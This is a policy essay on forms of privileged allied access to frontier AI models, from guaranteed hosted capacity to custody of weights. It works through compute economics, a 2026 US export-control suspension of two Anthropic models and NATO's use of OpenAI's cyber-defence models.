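# Forms of privileged allied access to frontier AI, from guaranteed API capacity to custody of model weights

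## What a state gives up by not training a frontier model, and six kinds of access it could be offered

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one from scratch takes a very large computing cluster, a great deal of data and specialist staff, and the few companies that do it are mostly American. Other states use these companies' models as customers. Privileged allied access means better terms than an ordinary customer gets: computing capacity reserved for the ally, a version of the model that the public cannot have, a copy that runs in the ally's own buildings, or a chance to test the model before release.

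Such access could also be part of a bargain in which one state, the recipient, promises not to train its own frontier models. In return, the supplier state, which has jurisdiction over the developer, promises the recipient use of that developer's models. Whether this is a good bargain for the recipient depends on how fully the access replaces what it gave up, and on how easily the supplier can withdraw it.

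### From a ministry's computer to the model and back

Suppose an official in a trade ministry wants a model to compare two drafts of an agreement. She pastes in the drafts and types a question. The ministry's software sends the text over the internet to the provider through its API (application programming interface), the rules one program follows to use another. The request includes a secret key that identifies the ministry's account. The provider's servers check the key and how much of its allowance the ministry has used. They then filter the text for forbidden requests and often add standing instructions that the official never sees.

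Then the text reaches the chips that hold the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a readable copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The chips combine the text with the weights in a very long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Using a finished model this way, as opposed to training it, is called inference. A second filter may check the answer before it goes back to the ministry.

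In hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines. Encryption protects the drafts as they cross the network, but the chips ordinarily work on readable text, so the provider can read and log both the question and the answer. It can also refuse the request, leave it in a queue, or pass it to a weaker model without telling anyone. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, can be run without the provider, but the ministry must then find the hardware and run the model itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between a model, which is the trained artefact, and a system, which is the model with its interface, data connections and safety filters. A state that receives weights has the model but still has to build the system around it.

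Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on the user's own data, so that it handles, say, a ministry's forms or a navy's jargon better than the general version. Evaluation is testing what a model can do, whether it could help someone build a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a determined person tries to get round them.

How well anyone can do either depends on how much access they have to the model. Hurel and colleagues use a scale of three levels. With black-box access, an outsider can send questions and see the answers, but learns almost nothing else. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each word, and can include fine-tuning. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data. The paper covers independent testers and not government regulators, but the scale applies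 equally well to a recipient state. An ordinary subscription gives a ministry black-box access, so it cannot be sure which model answered its question.

### The scale of frontier training

Hardware is the obvious obstacle for a middle-sized state that wants to train a frontier model. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU (which excludes Britain) 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025). The same memo puts the other G7 countries, including Britain, at a combined equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States.

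The American and Chinese shares are for May 2025 and come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the coverage of its dataset at 10–20% of world AI supercomputer performance. The shares are based on where machines are located, but their users may be elsewhere, since a British company can rent a cluster in Texas. The American share is also high by ownership, with five American cloud companies owning an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*.

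A worked estimate shows what this means for one country. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Britain's leading public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, as the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* records. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Large training runs keep chips usefully busy for perhaps 40% of that peak, because they spend the rest waiting for data and for one another. So:

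5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or a little over seven years.

The estimate depends on the assumed computing rate. Nvidia advertises 21 exaflops (21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for the whole machine, nearly four times the rate used here, because its figure assumes lower-precision arithmetic and favourable conditions. At that rate, the run would take just under two years. Either way, the machine could do nothing else during the run, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. To complete the run in 90 days, a state would need about 160,000 such chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's dataset, reports that xAI's Colossus cluster had a comparable number in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, hardware that cost $7 billion and a power draw of 300 megawatts. The two largest sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had combined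 computing power equal to about 2.12 million H100s, according to ITPro, enough to complete the run in about a week.

No larger British public machine has come into service since. *China Reclaims Global Supercomputing Crown With LineShine Debut* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Isambard-AI ranked highest of 11 British systems on the June 2026 Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The newer Sunrise machine at Culham, which serves fusion research, reached 34.8 petaflops on the Top500's standard test, compared with 216.5 for Isambard-AI. Commercial cloud operators seldom enter their clusters, so the list is a poor guide to private capacity.

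A much bigger commercial machine, with 23,040 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, was to open at Loughton in Essex. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) reports that the local network operator has told Nscale, the builder, that the grid cannot supply the site until the early 2030s. Microsoft, the main customer, has reportedly withdrawn, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Even if the machine had opened, it would have needed about eight months for the Grok 4 run, assuming each chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

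Money is a bigger problem for a sustained programme than for a single training run. Abecassis and colleagues use $480 million as the cost of training Grok 4, excluding salaries, and project $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028, assuming costs keep multiplying by 2.4 each year. They warn that the method is unreliable, and some forecasts they cite are much higher. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for the experiments and failed attempts around each successful run, and then for the next generation.

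On these numbers, Britain would be giving up only the option to build a frontier model later, since it was not about to build one now. It might use that option if costs fall or priorities change, or build a model with other countries, as Abecassis and colleagues propose. Britain therefore loses little by making the promise today, but the promise may also be worth less to the supplier, who gains little when an ally agrees not to do something it could not do anyway. The option could become considerably more valuable if pooling European, Canadian and Asian computing became a serious prospect.

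### Six losses

A state that does not train a frontier model gives up more than the model itself. It has six distinct losses, and an offer of access can make up for one without reducing another.

1. Use of the capability. The state's officials, soldiers, scientists and firms cannot do what the best model would let them do.
2. Assurance that use will continue. A provider, or the government above it, can degrade the service or end it. The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, in June 2026 took this out of the realm of the hypothetical.
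3. Secrecy. Queries carry documents, and a series of queries reveals what a ministry is worried about. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could copy such data for economic or political advantage.
4. The power to adapt and inspect the model. The developer decides what the model refuses, which values its training favours and which languages it handles well. A user with black-box access can observe the results of those choices and can do little to change them.
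5. Industry and skills. People learn to train large models by training them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a joint project that fell short of the frontier would leave its members with experienced researchers, good datasets and useful infrastructure. A subscription leaves much less behind.
6. Bargaining power. A state with a frontier model has a say when others write the rules for such models, and an alternative to fall back on when a supplier raises its price. A recipient that has promised not to train, and has let its research teams disperse, goes into each renewal of the contract with less to threaten.

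Abecassis and colleagues argue that such a state must choose between dependency and weakness. It can adopt American or Chinese systems and accept exposure to their makers' governments, or limit its use of them and fall behind. Because they are arguing for a joint project, they may overstate the dilemma. Suppliers want to keep their customers, and a ministry unhappy with one American developer can turn to another. Switching protects the ministry more against a company's decision than against a government's, since a single order from Washington can apply to every American developer.

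A state that trained its own model would still suffer some of the six losses, because it would need advanced chips, which in practice means American ones, as the same memo acknowledges. Any offer of access should therefore be compared with a national model that depends on foreign hardware.

An ally's offer should also be compared with what the state could get without promising anything, because the offer compensates for a promise only by as much as it improves on those alternatives. The state can already buy hosted access at the public price and download open-weight models. How far open models trail closed ones is disputed. Abecassis and colleagues put the gap at more than six months in their comparison of national strategies, but at about three months for certain capabilities in their discussion of imitation. They expect it to grow if security agencies begin to block the release of powerful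 weights.

### Access in place of ownership

The idea that people can use a model without possessing it came out of safety research. Under this approach, called structured access, a developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders work with the model through a controlled interface, with permissions that vary by group. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) treats structured access as an academic idea that later shaped research and policy. The paper describes any grant of access by three components: which part of the model it covers, what the user may do with that part (sample its answers, inspect it, fine-tune it or modify it), and which group of users gets the permission.

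Much of the case for structured access is that it can be reversed. Once weights are public, people around the world copy them and nobody can recall them. Kembery and colleagues therefore suggest that developers expand what users can do by reversible means, such as fine-tuning through an API. For a recipient state, reversibility is also a risk, because the control that lets the developer correct a mistake also lets the developer or its government cut off an ally. No redesign of the interface will remove that risk and still let the developer correct mistakes.

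*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to relations between states. It outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would buy, commission or develop advanced models and give its members access to them. Its main purpose would be to bring the technology to societies that the market serves badly. More speculatively, the paper suggests that the Collaborative could offer membership and the use of its models as a reward for joining a governance regime, such as one in which states agree to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. A promise to forgo frontier training is not among the paper's examples, but it would be a small extension of them.

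One of their precedents is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a state can draw on if its ordinary supply fails. The comparison is useful but limited. A stored model, unlike stored uranium, falls behind as newer ones appear, so the guarantee has to cover future models. The fuel bank also belongs to an international agency, and Ho and colleagues imagine a similarly neutral body behind the Collaborative, whereas in a deal between two allies, the state that guarantees the supply is also the one most able to interrupt it.

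Ho and colleagues name two difficulties that also apply here. Access alone does little for a country without the infrastructure and training to use it, though this is less of a problem for Britain or France than for the poorer countries they have in mind. The harder one is that models strong enough to be worth offering are also dangerous in the wrong hands, and every additional site with a copy of the weights is another place where someone could steal them. A supplier can therefore have genuine security reasons for offering its ally the weaker forms of access.

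Six forms are on offer or under discussion. Guaranteed capacity is hosted access with reserved computing power, so the recipient gets answers even when demand exceeds supply. A restricted version is offered only to vetted users and has fewer refusals, special tuning or clearance for classified networks. In on-premises deployment, the supplier's model runs on machines in the recipient's facilities, sometimes with no outside connection (air-gapped). Fine-tuning rights let the recipient train the model further on its own data. Early evaluation access lets a government body test a model before its public release. Custody of weights means that the recipient physically holds a copy of them, either readable or encrypted.

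The table gives the usual arrangement for each; individual contracts differ.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who owns the hardware | Who supplies updates | Who can read the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed capacity | Supplier | Supplier or its cloud company | Supplier | Supplier, within the limits of the contract |
| Restricted or classified version | Supplier, sometimes inside a secure government cloud | Supplier, cloud company or a government | Supplier | Cleared staff who run the service |
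| On-premises deployment | Recipient's site holds a copy under the supplier's licence, often sealed | Usually the recipient | Supplier, by delivery or a controlled connection | Recipient alone, if air-gapped |
| Fine-tuning rights | Usually the supplier, including the tuned copy | Usually the supplier | Supplier; the recipient must tune each new model afresh | Supplier, which may also see the training data |
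| Early evaluation access | Supplier | Usually the supplier | Supplier; each test covers one version | Supplier, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Custody of weights | Recipient | Recipient | Supplier, if it sends newer weights | Recipient alone |

The forms can overlap, because some concern where the model runs and others concern what the user may do with it. A defence ministry, for example, could run a restricted version on its own premises and have the right to fine-tune it. Early evaluation access differs from the others because it lets the recipient learn about a model but gives no general right to use it.

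### Four questions about revocation

Revocation means ending or degrading access. When comparing offers, it helps to ask who can revoke access, how they can do it, how much notice they would give, and what the recipient would have left afterwards.

The developer, the cloud company that runs its machines, and the supplier state may each be able to revoke access. A ministry's agreement with a developer binds the developer, but the developer's government can still override it. Only a commitment from that government addresses this larger risk.

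The act may be a legal order, a new licence requirement, or the termination or non-renewal of a contract. It may also be purely technical, such as disabling a key. Or the supplier may just stop sending updates, which breaks no promise if it never promised any. Degradation is harder to detect. A user who sees only questions and answers may need weeks of testing to show that the service has become slower or the model weaker, and by then the supplier may have an innocent explanation.

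A provider can disable a key without notice, though a contract might require months of notice before access ends. The notice period matters because a ministry needs time to connect its software to another model, repeat its tests and, if it had tuned the old model, tune the new one. Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments plan how to help the victims of "access retraction", which implies that some users will depend on a service they can't quickly replace.

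Residual value is what the recipient keeps after the arrangement ends. Hosted access leaves almost nothing beyond past answers and staff who know how to use such models. A copy on the recipient's own machines keeps working, unless it needs a fresh licence or a decryption key from the supplier. How long it stays useful depends on the task. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An unsupported copy will translate and summarise as well in its third year as in its first, but in cyber defence, where the attacker may be using a newer model, it could lose most of its value within months.

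## Hosted access withdrawn: the US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and allied states lost access on the same evening as everyone else. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Most of the affected users had ordinary hosted access and no promise from Washington, so their experience is a baseline for judging offers of privileged access.

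### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.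 R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* puts the shutdown before midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers that described a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow, that it had revealed only minor flaws already known to specialists, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a finding like this, new releases would practically stop across the industry. It later said that several of its older, weaker models had reproduced the results in its own tests.

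The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told the news site Axios that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the concern. Customers received no notice before the models stopped responding.

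Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June by allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence.

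Commerce had lifted the legal restrictions on both models, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited in practice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that, as of 30 June, the company had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to extend it to other partners, domestic and international. In a one-line update on 1 July, Anthropic announced that access to both models was back, but did not say who now had Mythos 5. An allied organisation in Project Glasswing could therefore still be waiting for Washington's agreement after the licence requirement had gone.

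| Dates in 2026 | Licence needed for foreign users | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | No | General public | Vetted partners |
| 12–26 June | Yes, for both models | None | None |
| 26–30 June | Yes, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations | None | More than 100 US institutions |
| From 30 June | No | General public, from 1 July | US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

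### How one letter stopped the service

The Export Administration Regulations are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To change the rules for a whole industry, BIS would normally publish a proposal and take comments, which is slow.

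BIS can avoid the delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence. Existing regulations allow this when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain users, so BIS does not have to write a new rule or observe a notice period. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

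Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might end up with the military-intelligence services of listed countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

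To issue the order, Commerce also had to treat the models themselves as controlled technology and their use as an export. For users abroad, its theory was that Anthropic was sending the model out of the country. For foreigners living in the United States, Commerce used the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in California as well as a ministry in Paris.

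Lutnick's letter demanded individually validated licences "until further notice", with civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could apply for permission, but for allies the requirement worked as a ban, because no company can file a separate application for each foreign customer of a mass-market service. Allies could not at first read the full letter, which became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, criticised one-off private directives for leaving the public uninformed.

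In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what criteria Anthropic would have to meet for Commerce to lift the order, and who would decide. Because of the process requirement, Commerce's speed is easier to justify on the military-intelligence ground than on the emerging-technology ground.

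On 26 June, Lutnick partially reversed the suspension. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, Annex A, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but gave no general criteria for exemption. Everyone else still needed a licence, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

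He lifted the rest on 30 June in return for undertakings from Anthropic. The company agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, the German broadcaster DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's list of commitments includes earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing capacity for government tests. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). All these promises were made to the US government, and foreign customers received no assurance that Commerce would not restrict access again, or any other promise.

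### Is using a model remotely an export?

The order's most doubtful claim is that a user who asks a model a question has received an export. When an official in London sends a prompt to Fable 5, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only text travels. Rozenshtein regards weights as the natural object of export control because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign staff but hardly any of its customers.

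BIS had itself taken the opposite view for years. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. And in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. It would be an odd bill to pass if Commerce already had the power. (Legislators do sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims, so this does not settle the matter.)

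Commerce's best answer may be that using a model can transfer its capability, which would make use a kind of release. In distillation, a rival laboratory puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the capability without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one. The analogy addresses the part of the order that concerned foreigners inside the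 United States. For users abroad, Commerce would still have to explain how Anthropic had exported a model that had not moved.

Another theory is that the models' answers were themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber tool might qualify, and it would clearly have reached the user. Rozenshtein finds this theory arguable, but it would justify a ban on every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter also named the two models but no category of output.

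Loveless, a lawyer more sympathetic to the government, notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that frontier models are just the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for having such a power but weaker evidence that the present regulations contain it, since the intangibility of software was never the difficulty. The military-intelligence provision does not fit an order this broad either. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a fear of diversion to foreign military-intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

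No court has ruled on Commerce's broad reading of its powers. Legion, an American legal-technology company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It had dropped the case by 7 July because the government had already withdrawn the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Commerce could try the same reading on another developer.

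The order's legal weakness did little to protect recipient states. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. A court might eventually have struck it down, but a ruling a year later would be of little use to a ministry that needed the model that week. A government that lost on export law could also try other legal powers, such as sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, although the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

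### Britain's reported request

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had helped Anthropic and the US government probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch. This gave Britain some claim to special treatment, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

Several outlets reported that Keir Starmer's government then asked for an exemption, and DW reported that the request was rejected. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* said that Downing Street spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House. It cited a source close to President Trump who had told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The *New York Post*, in a report republished in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), said that Starmer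 had requested a carve-out for British nationals and companies. An unnamed American official told the *Post* that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical".

The British government denied asking for access. Starmer's spokesman told Politico that nobody had sent such a request, according to *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, an article on the Russian technology site vc.ru. This account of the denial is second-hand, and the reports of a request rely on unnamed sources, so neither version is well established. Both could be true, because officials may have sounded out the White House without a formal request from the Prime Minister, and a government that had been turned down would have reason to stress that distinction. It is fairly likely that some British lobbying took place, but whether Starmer personally asked is unresolved.

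Britain got no exemption, and British users got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials had already indicated that any retreat would probably be global. For Mythos 5, however, Washington made exceptions for American institutions, which undercuts the claim that exemptions were illogical. The Commerce Department was able to draw up a list of trusted organisations within two weeks, and the same method would have allowed it to add the British Ministry of Defence or a French cyber agency.

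Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that allies would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Leaders at the G7 summit in France that week discussed access for "trusted partners", a proposal that would make some allied access more secure.

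### What the users had left

On 13 June, a foreign user of Fable 5 had only the model's past answers and three days' experience of using it. Anthropic's policy was to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, so it could still hold the user's queries after their access ended.

The model that came back on 1 July also had a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to satisfy the government and which blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users get a notice when this happens. But foreign customers had no say in the change, which Anthropic and the US government had negotiated, and they had no copy of the old version to keep using if they preferred it.

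The order of 12 June made no exception for allies, and applied to a NATO member's defence ministry on the same terms as to a company in Moscow. When the US government began to distinguish between users, it did so by their ties to American institutions. A foreign employee of a listed American bank would have regained Mythos 5 before an allied government did. Semafor also reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, apparently a reference to a telecommunications company in South Korea, a US ally. An ally's own firms can therefore be part of the supplier's reason for cutting off that ally.

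The US government has moved to protect itself against this kind of cutoff. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the suspension instructs national security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that Washington then made Anthropic withdraw access from allied governments, though it forbids any vendor to do the same to the United States. An ally could copy the American clause into its own contracts with vendors, but those contracts would not bind the US government.

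### How much weight the case can bear

Defenders of hosted access can point out that the interruption was short, affected one company with a troubled relationship with the administration, and left nearly all of its models running. Together, these facts are a fair reason not to treat June 2026 as a catastrophe. The practical damage to allies was probably small. The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been on the market for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it much.

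On 12 June, though, nobody outside Washington could know how short the suspension would be. Officials spoke of a few weeks, but the order had no end date. A nineteen-day suspension also affects some users more than others. A department that uses a model to summarise correspondence can wait, but more than a hundred cyber-security and technology executives complained, in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, who are racing attackers to find flaws in the same software.

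The suspension may have been short partly because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. American companies lost Fable 5 too, and executives from firms such as Google and Adobe lobbied for its return. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it would have cut off only foreigners, most of the domestic pressure would have disappeared, and the suspension might well have lasted longer. The staged return is weak evidence for this, since American institutions regained access first, and weak evidence against it, since everyone else had Fable 5 again within five days. Washington also has a commercial motive to keep foreign customers. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

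The point about a single company is only partly right. The administration did have a quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had already broken with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to send similar letters about comparable models. Yet on 26 June OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners approved by the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked for the limit. The government did not need to send an "is informed" letter to get it. An ally that had responded to the Anthropic order by moving to OpenAI would have kept GPT-5.5 but would not have had access to GPT-5.6. If personal hostility did contribute to the suspension, that should hardly reassure a foreign ministry, because its access would depend on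 quarrels it has no part in and cannot predict.

The strongest of the three points is that older models remained available. Opus 4.8 ran throughout, so a customer could switch to it the same night and might barely have noticed the difference in translation or drafting. The customer still lost the newest model's advantage over the previous one. That advantage is often a convenience for an ordinary business, but it would be the main thing a state wanted in return for giving up frontier training. Opus 4.8 was also available only because Lutnick had left it out of the letter. It ran on the same kind of hosted service under the same jurisdiction, so a ministry that fell back on it would have been relying on Washington not to restrict it too.

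## Guaranteed capacity: NATO's use of OpenAI's models

Hosted access can fail because of high demand as well as a government order. When too many customers want the same chips at once, some have to wait, and guaranteed capacity is a remedy for this. NATO's use of OpenAI's models gives an idea of how much computing an allied body can use, although nobody has announced that NATO's share is guaranteed.

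### What OpenAI announced

On 17 November 2026, at a NATO technology conference in Izmir, OpenAI announced that it was supplying NATO's core institutions with its advanced cyber-security models. The institutions get access through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's shared networks, and through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the permitted work includes reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming that suspected flaws are real, and writing and testing fixes. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

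A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, and providers bill by the token. A relatively small number of users could account for 300 billion tokens, because an AI agent that looks for flaws in a program works in many steps and may reread the same code at each one. OpenAI described its figure as "raw" input and output, which probably means it counted the rereading in full.

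OpenAI announced no reserved quantity, minimum speed, price or contract period. The "up to" in its usage figure also suggests the busiest month rather than a typical one. NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, said that wider use would help the agency understand its token consumption, "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions", as quoted in Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). NCIA therefore seems to be still comparing suppliers. The two sides may have agreed a guarantee in private, but the public record shows only heavy use.

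The arrangement also covers only the alliance's own institutions, so a member's defence ministry would need a separate deal, like the ones the French, German and Polish cyber agencies already have. In March, Techzine reported that OpenAI was considering a contract to put its models on NATO's unclassified networks, which would have reached far more staff. It is unclear whether the November arrangement grew out of those talks.

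### How a provider rations its chips

A chip can process many customers' requests at once, until it reaches the limit of its memory or speed. A provider therefore gives each customer a rate limit, a maximum number of tokens per minute. Requests can still queue, because the provider may sell more capacity than its chips can deliver when all customers use their full limits at the same time.

OpenAI sells different places in that queue. In September 2026, its best public model, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at the standard rate, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. Two options cost half as much: Batch, which returns the work within 24 hours, and Flex, which is slower than standard and, OpenAI warns, sometimes unavailable. Fast mode, which OpenAI called priority processing until July, cost twice the standard rate.

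Fast mode gets a customer quicker service but no larger allowance, since it shares a rate limit with standard processing. It also has a rule about surges. A customer who sends at least a million tokens a minute, and increases that by more than 50% within 15 minutes, may find some requests dropped to standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. NATO's busiest month was well above that threshold on average:

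300 × 10⁹ ÷ (30 × 24 × 60 × 60) ≈ 116,000 tokens a second, or about 6.9 million a minute.

An attack on NATO's networks is the kind of event that would make its use of the models jump by 50% in 15 minutes. OpenAI says it rarely downgrades requests, and only when Fast mode is already running slowly and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. In a large attack, both conditions could easily hold, because other defenders would be turning to the same models.

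Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, publishes a speed target for priority customers. For GPT-5.5 it was more than 100 tokens a second, 99% of the time. This target measures the speed of a single answer, whereas NATO's 116,000 is the total for all its users at once. A useful guarantee needs both numbers, because a service that answers each request quickly may still handle too few at once, and one that handles many may be slow.

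With reserved throughput, the provider sets computing capacity aside for one customer, who pays for it whether or not they use it. OpenAI has sold something close to this since May 2026 under the name Guaranteed Capacity. Customers commit to a level of annual spending for one, two or three years and can request more than a billion tokens a minute, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*. NATO averaged about 0.7% of that rate in its busiest month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would offer the scheme until it had sold its current allocation. He also said OpenAI would keep enough capacity for its own products, including ChatGPT (Quartz, 2026), so even customers with a guarantee share OpenAI's computing capacity with those products.

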